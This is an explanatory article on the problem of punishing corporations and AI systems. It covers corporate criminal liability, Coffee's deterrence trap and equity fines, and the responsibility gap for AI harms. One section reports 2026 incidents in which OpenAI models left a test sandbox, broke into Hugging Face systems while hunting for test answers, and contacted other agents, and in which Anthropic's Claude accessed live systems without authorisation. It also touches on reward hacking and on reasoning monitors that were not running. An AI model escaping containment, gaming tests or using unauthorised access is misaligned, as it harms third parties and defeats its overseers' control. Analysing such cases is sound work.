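# "No soul to damn, no body to kick": the problem of punishing corporations and AI systems

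## Thurlow's remark and the purposes of punishment

Criminal law developed around human offenders, who can feel guilt and go to prison. Corporations and AI systems fit that model badly. Lawyers who write about this difficulty often start from a remark by Edward Thurlow (1731–1806), who headed the English judiciary as Lord Chancellor for most of the period from 1778 to 1792. Thurlow supposedly asked why anyone would expect a corporation to have a conscience when it has "no soul to be ...".

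### Where the saying comes from

It is uncertain whether Thurlow ever said it. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), an article on corporate sentencing that takes its title from the remark, cites M. King's 1977 book *Public Policy and the Corporation* as the source of the question. A footnote adds that in one version, "probably apocryphal", Thurlow continued in a stage whisper that "by God, it ought to have both". The source for the whisper is a 1942 dictionary of quotations by the American journalist H. L. Mencken.

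Young (2025), in *No body to incarcerate*, looked for both books. King prints the question on the first page as a bare quotation. Young could not find the 1942 Mencken, but the 1962 edition attributes the "by God" line to "an unnamed Western judge", who complained that a corporation has "no pants to kick". Mencken took it from a 1932 book. Young suspects that Coffee combined two entries, and the whispered line does look more like an American joke than one from Georgian London.

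Thurlow's remark appears in print in two wordings. John Poynder's *Literary Extracts* of 1844 quotes him as saying that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" and therefore do as they like. The version with the kicking appears in Archibald Alison's *History of Europe* of 1852, according to Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Corporations — No Soul to Damn, No Body to Kick*, a short web page that gives page references for both. Young prefers the version from Poynder, who collected quotations and was about 27 when Thurlow died. But Poynder marked the entry "Miscellaneous", a label he explains in his preface as meaning that he had either read the passage somewhere he could no longer identify or was printing it for the first time. Both books came out some forty years after Thurlow's death, and he may have used either wording or neither.

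The idea was certainly not Thurlow's own. By the early 1820s, "Corporate bodies have no soul" was a stock phrase that the essayist William Hazlitt could put at the head of *On Corporate Bodies*. Both halves of Thurlow's joke, the missing soul and the missing body, already appear in Sir Edward Coke's report of a case decided in 1612. Thomas Sutton had left money for a school and hospital at the London Charterhouse, and his heirs argued that the corporation meant to receive it had never been validly created. The judges upheld the corporation. Coke's report describes a corporation as "invisible, immortal" and existing only in the eye of the law. Corporations therefore cannot commit treason or be outlawed or excommunicated, "for they have no souls", and they cannot swear loyalty to a lord, because an invisible body cannot appear in person to do it.

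A seventeenth-century law reporter credited a very similar saying to Sir Roger Manwood, a judge who died in 1592. Manwood made the procedural point that nobody could serve a subpoena on a corporation, because it had no conscience or soul. The subpoena was the writ that brought a defendant before the Court of Chancery, which claimed to judge by conscience rather than the strict rules of the common law. The Lord Chancellor presided over that court, so a quip about corporations having no conscience would have come naturally to anyone who held Thurlow's office.

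The oldest version of this argument comes from the medieval Church, whose courts had punished misbehaving corporate bodies, such as cathedral chapters, by excommunicating them. Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254, forbade the practice because, in Coffee's summary, a corporation had no soul and so could not lose one. Members could still be punished, but they had to be excommunicated individually for the penalty to have any effect. Other church lawyers disagreed with his premise, and the standard medieval commentary on canon law taught that a corporate body could commit a crime, though it rarely did.

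### How a corporation can commit a crime

A corporation is a *legal person*, meaning that the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties, to sue and to be sued. A railway company owns its track, signs contracts in its own name and is liable for its own debts, and it remains the same company after every shareholder, director and employee has been replaced. This is the sense in which Coke called corporations immortal. A rule of law can make something a legal person even if it has no mind, and towns, hospitals and charities are legal persons too. AI systems are not, so someone injured by a chatbot's advice can sue the company behind it but not the chatbot.

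Crime is harder to attribute to a being without a mind than property or debt, because most crimes require *culpability*, a blameworthy state of mind that accompanies the act. Smith (2022), writing in the *Journal of Corporation Law*, quotes a later catchphrase for this combination of act and mental state, an "evil-doing hand and evil-meaning mind". Culpability comes in degrees, even when the harm is the same. Suppose a flowerpot falls from a balcony and kills a passer-by. If the owner threw it at him, she acted with intent. If she had balanced it on the rail, knew it might fall and left it there anyway, she was reckless. If she never thought of the danger but any careful person would have, she was negligent. If an earthquake shook the pot loose from a sound bracket, she is not culpable.

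For a long time, a corporation could officially be none of these under the common law, the judge-made law of England and of the countries that inherited it. The most basic obstacle, according to Leigh (2018), in *The Criminal Liability of Corporations and Other Groups*, was that a corporation could not think or act for itself. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard account of English law, held that corporations lacked the free will that crime requires. Smith reports that this rule survived attacks in the late nineteenth century, apart from exceptions for public nuisance and some other minor offences.

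Practice did not always follow the rule. *Zur Geschichte und Theorie der Verbandsstrafbarkeit*, a comparative study of Anglo-American and German law, finds that corporate criminal liability was widespread from the Middle Ages onward and never entirely disappeared in England before 1800. *The Rationale of Punishment*, by the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, supports this finding. It treats punishing a whole corporation for the wrongs of some of its members as part of the English law he knew. Bentham thought that only necessity could justify this. One had to show that the guilty could not be punished without the innocent, and that their combined suffering would not outweigh the good the punishment would do.

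In the United States the Supreme Court dropped Blackstone's rule in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad. A manager in the railroad's freight department had agreed to pay secret rebates to sugar shippers, which a federal statute prohibited. The company objected that a fine would punish its innocent stockholders, but the Court upheld the conviction. By then corporations carried on most of the country's interstate trade, and immunity would have left the government few ways to control them.

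Because a company has no mind of its own, the Court attributed an employee's state of mind to it. It did so under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", the rule that charges an employee's act to the employer. The rule came from civil law, where it lets a pedestrian hit by a delivery van claim damages from the firm as well as the driver. In criminal law, it applies when an employee commits an offence, with the state of mind the offence requires, in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The law then attributes both the act and the state of mind to the company. In American federal law, the employee's rank makes no difference, and a company usually cannot escape liability by showing that it had forbidden the conduct. If a dispatcher at a haulage firm falsifies the drivers' hours to keep the lorries moving, the law treats the firm as having knowingly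 falsified records. Coffee cites a count of 574 corporations convicted in the federal courts between 1976 and 1979, so such convictions are not rare.

English courts chose a narrower rule, under which a company was at fault only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" was at fault. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price when only full-price packets were on the shelf. The House of Lords acquitted the company because the person at fault was a branch manager who had failed to check, and he did not count as its directing mind. The rule made large companies harder to convict of serious offences than small ones, because the people at the top of a large company seldom commit the offence themselves.

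Neither rule finds any guilt in the corporation itself. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Regulation of Corporate Ethics* (2019) reports two medieval explanations that the American law professor Albert Alschuler has offered for convicting companies. One is the deodand, an object such as a cartwheel that had killed somebody and that its owner had to forfeit. On this view, convicting a company is like striking the wheel, and Alschuler regards both as the same mythology. The other is frankpledge, under which a group of households answered collectively for each member's conduct and so had a reason to police one another. On this view, the company's guilt is only a device for putting pressure on the people inside it. Another page from the Australian Law Reform Commission criticises the "directing mind" test by comparing it to declaring a bus to be a person and then examining the driver's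 thoughts to decide whether the bus is guilty. *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022) concludes that corporate criminal liability has still not overcome the scepticism it has always faced.

### What punishment is for

Whether any of this matters depends on what a conviction is supposed to achieve. If a man drives home drunk and injures a cyclist, a court might punish him for any of five reasons.

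- **Retribution** means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it. Suppose the driver has since gone blind, will never drive again, and nobody else will hear of the sentence. A judge who would still punish him is relying on retribution.
- **Deterrence** means preventing wrongdoing by the threat of a penalty, to the offender or to others. It has worked if the driver's neighbour reads about the case and takes a taxi home from the next party.
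- **Incapacitation** means making an offender unable to offend again. The court can impound the man's car or send him to prison.
- **Reform** means changing offenders so that they no longer want to do wrong, or no longer slip into it. Here that might be a course of treatment for his drinking.
- **Public condemnation** is the official declaration that the act was wrong. A guilty verdict in open court gives the cyclist that much even if the fine is small, whereas a parking charge of the same amount carries no such message.

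These reasons can conflict. Retribution is a response to what the man did, so it rules out any punishment if he was not culpable, for instance because someone had spiked his drink. Deterrence is meant to prevent future offences, and taken alone it could justify a savage sentence for a trivial offence if that frightened enough people.

### Soul and body

Most of these purposes depend on either the soul or the body in Thurlow's remark. The soul stands for the capacity for guilt and conscience. Retribution depends on this capacity because only someone who could have known and chosen better can deserve to suffer for a choice. Reform also depends on it, at least in the traditional sense of remorse followed by a change of heart. The body stands for something a court can confine or hurt. Incapacitation depends on it most directly. Deterrence depends on it because a threat works only on someone with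 something to lose, and a person with no money has only their liberty to lose.

Hazlitt offered an explanation for why a corporation seems to lack a soul even though its members have them. Each member shares the benefit and blames the others, he wrote, so private conscience is extinguished in all of them and the body as a whole feels "neither shame, remorse, gratitude, nor goodwill". Under *respondeat superior*, a court can attribute one employee's guilty mind to the company, which satisfies the legal definition of the crime but doesn't show that the company deserves blame. Some philosophers think a company can deserve blame in its own right. *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) argues that a corporation is a rational agent that exists separately from its members. Sceptics often reply that a moral agent must be capable of emotion. Rich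 responds that corporations are emotional entities too, a claim many defenders of corporate agency would not make.

The public can hear a company condemned whether or not the company feels anything, and Gomez Jara (2020) cites an argument by the law professor Samuel Buell that the blame itself would deter corporate misconduct. But Gomez Jara insists that blaming an entity is a serious matter and requires "something beyond bare incorporation". On this view, a company that exists only as an entry in a register would be a legal person but not a fit object of blame.

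The lack of a body is a more practical problem, because a company can't be imprisoned. A court can in principle dissolve one, which is the closest equivalent to incapacitation, but American courts rarely do, and the people who ran it may be free to set up another. That leaves financial penalties as the main threat. Coffee applied Thurlow's remark to this problem, asking how far fines can deter an offender that has "no body to incarcerate". In 2011 the philosopher Peter Asaro adapted the remark to robots, which have a body to kick but, he argued, still no soul to damn.

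## Why fines fail to deter corporations, and what Coffee proposed

Courts can fine a company but can't imprison it, and American courts long set these fines very low. In the country's most famous price-fixing case, in which makers of electrical equipment colluded during the 1950s, the average corporate offender paid $16,550. Coffee argued in 1981 that the bigger fines critics usually call for would often fail too. Some companies could not pay them, the managers who commit the crimes have interests that differ from the company's, and people who had done nothing wrong would bear much of the cost.

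### The deterrence trap

The economics of crime treats an offender as someone who compares costs with benefits. The cost that matters is the *expected punishment cost*, the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught and convicted. A fine deters only if

fine × probability of conviction > gain.

Suppose a company could make $1 million from a crime. If conviction were certain, any fine above $1 million would outweigh the gain. If the chance of conviction is 25%, a fine of $4 million only cancels the gain, because a quarter of $4 million is $1 million. At 8%, the break-even fine is $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that, and raising the legal maximum would not help, because a fine beyond what the company can pay is no more frightening than one that ruins it. Coffee called this the *deterrence trap*. For the $10 million company, it arises whenever the chance of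 conviction is below 10%. The trap matters much less for individuals, because even a penniless offender can go to prison.

Borrowing doesn't help much, since few banks would lend to a newly convicted company that may also face claims for damages. Paying in instalments reduces the fine's real value unless the court charges interest.

The number of companies in the trap depends on how often the authorities catch them. Coffee thought most corporate crimes were easy to hide, because the victims often don't know that anyone has harmed them. Shoppers can't tell that a cartel has raised a price, for example, and patients can't tell that a drug's maker has hidden a side effect. He suspected that economists had overlooked this because they mostly studied price-fixing, which is harder to hide than most corporate crimes. It takes several companies and many employees, and the conspirators must recruit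 any new competitor or drive it out, whereas a single company can dump waste illegally. The gains from corporate crime can also be very large, as when a $50,000 bribe wins a $50 million contract. Coffee's arithmetic is sound, but he had no figures for the rate of detection and admitted that nobody did, so in 1981 he could only guess how many companies were in the trap.

### Managers and their own risks

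The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but particular people decide whether to break the law. Coffee imagined a division manager who can secure a foreign arms sale only by bribing an official. The manager considers a criminal conviction three times as bad as dismissal. If he pays the bribe, he has a 25% chance of conviction. If he refuses and loses the sale, he has a 75% chance of dismissal. Counting dismissal as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for bribery and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for refusal. If the risk of conviction were slightly lower, bribery would be the safer choice for him, and his calculation does not include the fine on the company.

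Head office in a large company may demand 15% more profit and leave the means to the division, so a manager can feel pressed to pay bribes without being told to. Coffee therefore placed most corporate crime at the lower and middle levels of management. Engineers at Ford, for example, rigged the emissions tests on its cars, and the company paid $7 million in penalties. Coffee reasoned that senior managers would hardly have approved, because the rigging could not have gone undiscovered for long. Managers may also break the law out of loyalty to a small group, as well as out of fear. At a chemical company that dumped mercury into the Niagara River, the plant manager seems to have feared that the company would close his plant if it had to pay to follow the rules. Coffee conceded that he had deliberately exaggerated the pressure on managers, and that most companies accept some excuses for a missed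 target.

Chicago School economists replied that a large enough fine would make a company discipline its own staff, and that it could do this better than the state because it already supervises them and can dismiss someone on suspicion without a trial. Coffee answered that the deterrence trap often rules out a large enough fine. As long as the crime is profitable on average, the company will regard a convicted employee as unlucky rather than disloyal, and it has little reason to watch the others more closely. Some offences are also easy to hide from an employer, and companies seldom disciplined their senior executives even after a conviction. The economists' reply is more convincing for a rich company that could pay the necessary fine, and there Coffee had to rely on his argument about who ends up paying it.

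### Overspill

When a corporation is fined, part of the penalty falls on people who did nothing wrong. Coffee called this part *overspill*, and wrote that "when the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes." Shareholders suffer first, because their shares lose value. Creditors are next, since the company is now more likely to default. If the fine is large enough to threaten the company's survival, the company will cut costs by dismissing workers who gained nothing from the crime. And where competition is weak, it can raise its prices and pass the fine on to the customers the law was meant to protect.

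The overspill from a penalty can do more damage than the crime. In one of Coffee's examples, the makers of potato crisps conspire for years to add three cents to the price of a bag. The damages come to $100 million, which American competition law triples to $300 million. Factories close, and the money goes mostly to grocery chains that had already passed the extra three cents on to their customers. Large penalties also push innocent companies to settle. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit has an expected loss of $3 million, so it saves money by settling for $2.5 million even if it did nothing wrong. In 1978, the government accused the major cardboard box makers of price-fixing, and most settled the private lawsuits that followed, for an estimated total of $310 million. Two of the largest fought the criminal charges and were acquitted.

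Judges and prosecutors can foresee these effects, which Coffee thought was why they avoid harsh penalties. Between 1967 and 1970 the maximum fine for a competition offence was only $50,000 per count, yet the Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won. A judge who planned a $25 million fine could expect a warning from the company that it would have to close plants, followed by letters from unions, newspapers and members of Congress. But sympathy for workers can't be the whole explanation. The electrical manufacturers who paid such small fines also paid about $600 million to settle private lawsuits, and damages drain a company's cash just as a fine does. Coffee argued that courts accept large payments when the money compensates victims.

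Coffee wanted to punish both the company and its managers. The deterrence trap rarely protects managers, because they can go to prison and usually gain little personally from the crime. But if only managers were at risk, a company could go on demanding impossible results, express shock when a manager broke the law to achieve them, and hire a replacement. In the bribery example, the manager's position improves only if his superiors stop threatening to dismiss him, and punishing the company gives them a reason to stop. Prosecuting both is also efficient, because much of the evidence is the same and each defendant can win a lighter sentence by incriminating the other.

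### The equity fine

Coffee's main proposal was to collect very large fines in shares instead of cash. Suppose a company has nine million shares worth $10 each. A court orders it to issue one million new shares and give them to a state fund for victims of crime. The fund now owns a tenth of the company. No cash has left the business, so it is still worth $90 million, but each share is now worth $9. The old shareholders have lost $9 million between them, and the fund can sell its shares for that amount. A cash fine of $9 million would have come out of the money available for wages, suppliers and new equipment.

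An *equity fine* can also be larger than a cash fine, because a company's share price reflects the future profits investors expect. A young company may have little cash and few assets but a high market value. Suppose the company that needed a $12.5 million fine has assets of $10 million, while investors value it at $20 million. A cash fine would bankrupt it. An equity fine would give the fund 62.5% of its shares and leave the business running. If investors valued it at only $10 million, however, all its shares together would not cover the fine. An equity fine is therefore still limited, by what the whole company is worth rather than by what it can pay in cash, although Coffee wrote that it would outflank the deterrence trap.

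Coffee expected the fine to affect managers as well. It would reduce the value of their share options and create a large block of shares that a hostile bidder could buy to begin a takeover. Senior managers, who often lose their jobs in takeovers, would therefore watch their subordinates more closely. Investors would pay less for shares in companies that looked likely to offend, particularly if the fine rose from, say, 1% of the shares for a first conviction to 20% for a third. These effects would reach the division manager with the arms contract only indirectly. He probably owns few shares, and the fine will change his behaviour only if the people above him start to fear a conviction more than a lost sale.

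The simplest objection to the equity fine is that the shareholders did nothing wrong. Coffee rejected the common answer that they profited from the crime, because many of those who profited will have sold their shares before anyone discovers it. He argued that the equity fine spreads the loss evenly, and that most shareholders own shares in more than one company, while most workers have only one job. Shareholders could also sue the managers responsible, he said, although his footnotes describe the obstacles to such lawsuits as overwhelming. These arguments show that shareholders can bear the loss more easily than workers can, but not that shareholders deserve it, so the equity fine has to be justified by deterrence rather than retribution. Coffee accepted this, and thought that the search for retributive reasons to punish companies had misled scholars.

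### Publicity and probation

Coffee expected less from publicity aimed at a company. Governments write dull publicity, and companies can answer it with advertisements. Drivers went on buying Gulf's petrol after the scandal over the oil company's illegal political payments. If customers did stay away, workers would suffer just as they do from a fine. He preferred to expose individuals through a detailed report by an independent lawyer. One such report on Gulf became a paperback bestseller and hastened the departure of some of its senior officials.

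Probation would let a court supervise changes inside a convicted company, with a suspended fine to enforce them. The model was Allied Chemical, which had let a toxic pesticide, Kepone, into Chesapeake Bay. A settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, required the company to investigate its environmental risks. Consultants found that its executives could assess safety standards in fewer than 20% of its activities. Allied set up a committee to review toxic hazards and began to base about a third of each plant manager's pay on safety. Recorded injuries at its plants fell by 75% between 1975 and 1979. This drop is encouraging, but it comes from a single company with no comparison group, and managers whose pay depends on few injuries also have a reason to report fewer.

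### What later evidence shows about fines

Fines have grown enormously since 1981, and American courts can now put companies on probation. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) argues that the penalties are still too small to deter. He cites the law professor Brandon Garrett's calculation that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $20 million. Standard Chartered, a British bank, allegedly made $7 billion by evading American sanctions on Iran and paid $674 million in penalties. If the chance of detection was 25%, the fine would have had to be $28 billion to cancel that gain, which Coffee thinks would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

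His example of the French bank BNP Paribas is weaker. The bank paid a record $8.9 billion, which he describes as at most 30 cents for every dollar it gained. That implies a gain of about $30 billion, several years' profit for a bank of that size, so the $30 billion may be the value of the forbidden transactions rather than what BNP earned from them.

Coffee also notes that share prices seldom fall when the authorities announce a record fine. Facebook's share price rose by 1.8% on the day of its $5 billion penalty in 2019. This proves little on its own, since investors may have expected something worse. Share prices usually fall when the scandal breaks, and a study of 132 corporate frauds that he cites found that the damage to reputation far exceeded the legal penalties. So companies have more to fear than the simple formula suggests, although they can avoid much of the publicity by settling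 early.

There is now some evidence on detection too. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School studied the internal records of several large multinationals and found about two recorded cases of misconduct per company per week. Some of these may not have been crimes, but the number is far higher than public enforcement figures suggest. Companies also rarely report themselves. American sentencing rules offer a lighter penalty to those that do, but according to Coffee, only five of more than 3,000 sentenced companies had received it.

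Coffee's newest proposal deals with senior managers, who can encourage lawbreaking without ordering it. While a convicted company is on probation, the court would limit the bonuses and share awards of its executives as a group. This would remove an incentive to take risks and give all of them a reason to restrain reckless colleagues. Coffee calls this a modified form of medieval frankpledge. He concedes that prosecutors may be unable to insist on such terms, because they often need a settlement more than the company does.

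No American legislature has adopted the equity fine, though Scotland and Australia have studied it and drafted legislation. Coffee thinks the case for it has become stronger, because investment institutions now own over 70% of the shares in large American companies and have the votes to replace bad managers. But he acknowledges that they have little reason to do so, because they own shares in thousands of companies and a fine on one of them barely affects their returns.

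### Reforming or restricting the company instead

Overspill has also changed how prosecutors work. In 2002 they criminally charged Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms. The firm lost at trial and collapsed, and some 75,000 jobs were lost. Little was left of it when the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005. Conviction can destroy a company even without a large fine, because the company may automatically lose licences or the right to government contracts. Prosecutors now often prefer a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which they hold back the charges while the company carries out agreed reforms and usually pays a penalty.

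In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis (2018) proposes abolishing corporate fines and having courts take over the reforms. Under his "character theory", a court should punish a company only by forcing it to correct the features of its organisation that led to the crime, which might include its reporting lines or the way it pays its managers. This idea is alarming when applied to people, and the title alludes to Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent young man until he is incapable of violence. Diamantis replies that a company has no freedom or dignity for such treatment to violate. This kind of reform also doesn't require remorse, so it doesn't matter that a company has no soul.

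It is less clear that a court can rehabilitate a company. Coffee doubts that anyone can, and Diamantis himself notes that some scholars question whether prosecutors take the reforms in their agreements seriously. Miriam Baer objects to the punitive side of character theory and prefers a more regulatory approach. Diamantis (2019) replies in *From Here to There* that character theory may be the most promising way to achieve what she wants.

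Thomas (2019), in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, argues that the internal reforms companies now have to make are intricate and may not work. He proposes incapacitation instead. A court can't lock up a company, but it can bar a bank from handling a certain kind of payment, or a drug company from marketing a certain kind of medicine. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company has stopped selling something, but it is much harder to verify that its culture has changed. In a response, *Corporate Incapacitation* (2019), Diamantis accepts that the law can incapacitate a company without physically restraining it. Such bans also have overspill, because people who worked in the forbidden line of business may lose their jobs. A narrow ban would limit that damage, but a company that depends on a single product may not survive it.

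## Who can be blamed when an AI system causes harm

Most corporate crimes involve someone who knew what they were doing, such as a manager who paid a bribe or a dispatcher who falsified drivers' hours. A court can attribute that person's state of mind to the company. When an AI system causes harm, there may be no such person. The people who built it may have meant well, taken reasonable care and still not foreseen the harm.

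### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm caused by an AI system for which it seems unfair to hold any person responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*.

His argument starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. This works well for ordinary products. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect it.

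Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building misused the lift. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody at the company could have predicted what it would do. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable even if its makers did everything correctly.

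Matthias thought programmers were gradually losing control. In a conventional program, someone writes every line and can find and correct mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning after they sell it, even those tests go out of date. Matthias didn't expect society to give up such machines, because simpler programs could not do the same work.

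Matthias's argument is weakest on what counts as predicting a harm. The manufacturer could have known that the lift would sometimes strand people, even if it could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society shares their cost through taxes and insurance. The gap is therefore most troubling when the harm is too serious to accept as an accident.

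### A war crime with no criminal

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

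The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system could choose the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. The more a system learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect what its programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies usually hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same applies to weapons that are merely inaccurate. He thinks it doesn't apply to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it. The only remaining candidate is the machine, which he rules out because he thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

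Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Human Rights Watch (2015) found similar obstacles to assigning responsibility in criminal law. A programmer might neither intend nor foresee the crime, and commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Spadaro adds that this doctrine requires a subordinate whom a court could punish, which a weapon is not.

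Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers suggests a reply to the claim that nobody is to blame. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the commander doesn't fully control, yet is too young to deserve punishment for them. Most people would still blame the commander for giving the child a rifle. Likewise, if it is wrong to send an autonomous weapon into battle, as Sparrow believes, whoever sends it has done something wrong.

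Schieman rejects Sparrow's argument on similar grounds, treating the weapon as a tool and holding people responsible for the robots they deploy. This reply depends on blaming people for taking risks. Someone who balances a flowerpot on a balcony rail doesn't choose whom it hits, but can still be guilty of recklessness. Deploying an AI system can be reckless in the same way, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm. The reply fails if the risk was small and the developers took every sensible precaution. Many victims will also want a stronger verdict than recklessness, because it is a lesser fault than deliberate killing.

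### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher discusses the difference between the blame available and the blame people want. He thinks compensating victims is fairly easy, because the law can make a company pay whether or not it was at fault, or an insurance fund can pay. Retribution is harder because it requires someone who deserves to suffer.

Danaher argues that people who have been harmed look for a culpable wrongdoer. He cites experiments in which people chose punishments according to what the offender deserved, even when they said they favoured deterrence. As robots do more work, they will cause a larger share of injuries. The robots will not be culpable, and often their makers won't be either. A large team may have built the machine, with each member bearing only a small share of any blame. The result is a *retribution gap*, in which people want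 to see someone punished for the harm a machine caused, but no one deserves the punishment.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do when they can't satisfy their wish to punish, and especially that they will find scapegoats. A court might stretch the definition of gross negligence to convict a programmer. A manufacturer might deflect blame onto the machine. In one experiment, people held a robot more responsible the more human it looked, so a company could deflect more blame by making its robots look human. If the courts punish nobody, the public may lose confidence in them, and some people may take revenge themselves. Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, who could argue for a system that concentrates on reducing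 harm.

One proposal for closing the gap is to announce in advance that senior executives will answer for any robot their company releases, much as military commanders answer for their troops. This would give them a strong reason to be careful, but a strict version could produce the scapegoats Danaher fears. After the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A milder rule that held executives responsible only for what they knew about would let many of them go free. Danaher adds that a harsh rule might delay useful inventions such as safer cars, and that it would be hard to apply to a robot built by a loose network of volunteers.

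### Blaming the group

The philosopher Philip Pettit would blame the company as well as the people in it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, quote his argument that individual responsibility is always likely to fall short in a large organisation because its members are often "blamelessly ignorant of how their contributions will affect corporate performance". An engineer may approve a component without knowing that another department has removed the safety device it depends on. Pettit and his co-author Christian List argue that holding the company responsible can make up this shortfall.

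Bhargava and Velasquez reply that there may be no shortfall to make up. A bad outcome doesn't create a fixed amount of blame that someone must bear. If a bridge collapses and each engineer deserves only a little blame, the firm doesn't automatically deserve the rest. Blaming the firm requires separate evidence that it did something wrong. This is a good answer to Pettit, and an equally good one to anyone who infers from a terrible accident with an AI system that somebody must be guilty.

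Pettit also argues from incentives. If groups can't be held responsible, people could organise themselves so that a group does harm for them and no member is fully to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who sets up a company for this purpose is to blame for doing so. Their answer covers deliberate schemes, but not a company whose departments have simply grown apart, so that nobody sees the whole of a danger. Such a company may have little reason to change unless it faces a penalty itself.

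### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

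Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, each at a different outside organisation, in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to live systems. These tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

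The Hugging Face break-in fits Matthias's description less well than it first appears to. OpenAI wrote that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", and nobody at the company seems to have expected this one, but the general kind of behaviour was familiar. AI systems have long found ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. OpenAI illustrates this with a boat-racing game from a decade ago, in which the system kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. There were also specific warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents.

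OpenAI also had more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer. It had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because it is for the August versions of the monitors, after the company had studied the incident. Even so, it is hard to argue that nobody could have prevented the break-in.

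It is less clear that any individual deserves much blame. When the agents' activity caused a security incident in early July, the leaders who handled it did not realise that agents were communicating with one another, or how much that mattered. One group had seen the warning signs, and another had to decide what to do. This resembles Pettit's blameless ignorance, although OpenAI's account is too general to show whether anyone was careless. By Bhargava and Velasquez's reasoning, the break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI was at fault, so the case against the company has to rest on the missed warnings and the missing monitors. Anthropic's incidents raise a different difficulty, because they involved a misunderstanding between two companies, and each could say that the other should have checked the connection.

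The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a company that builds one of the most powerful models to work out what harm it could do and take steps to limit that harm. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent the companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers say this exemption prevents regulators from acting on such tests.

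According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter disagree and think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A spokesperson for the European Commission, to which the AI Office belongs, said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

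### Convicting the company

In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the law professor Thomas Weigend proposes a way to bring harm caused by robots under criminal law. He explains that the usual rules of corporate crime are little help because they require an employee at fault, and it may be impossible to find one. A legislature could treat the robot as an employee and attribute its conduct to the company. But a robot makes no blameworthy decision for a court to attribute, so in practice the company would be guilty whenever its robot did harm. Weigend thinks this would discourage useful technology and conflict with European principles of criminal justice.

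He would look for the fault in how the company is organised. A dog's owner can't predict everything the dog will do but is still expected to train and supervise it. In the same way, a company that puts a robot to work without proper testing or supervision has done something wrong itself. Weigend would allow a conviction only if three conditions hold:

- **Control.** Someone at the company could control the system. Weigend borrows a definition from Diamantis, who counts the power to design an algorithm, change it, override it or shut it down.
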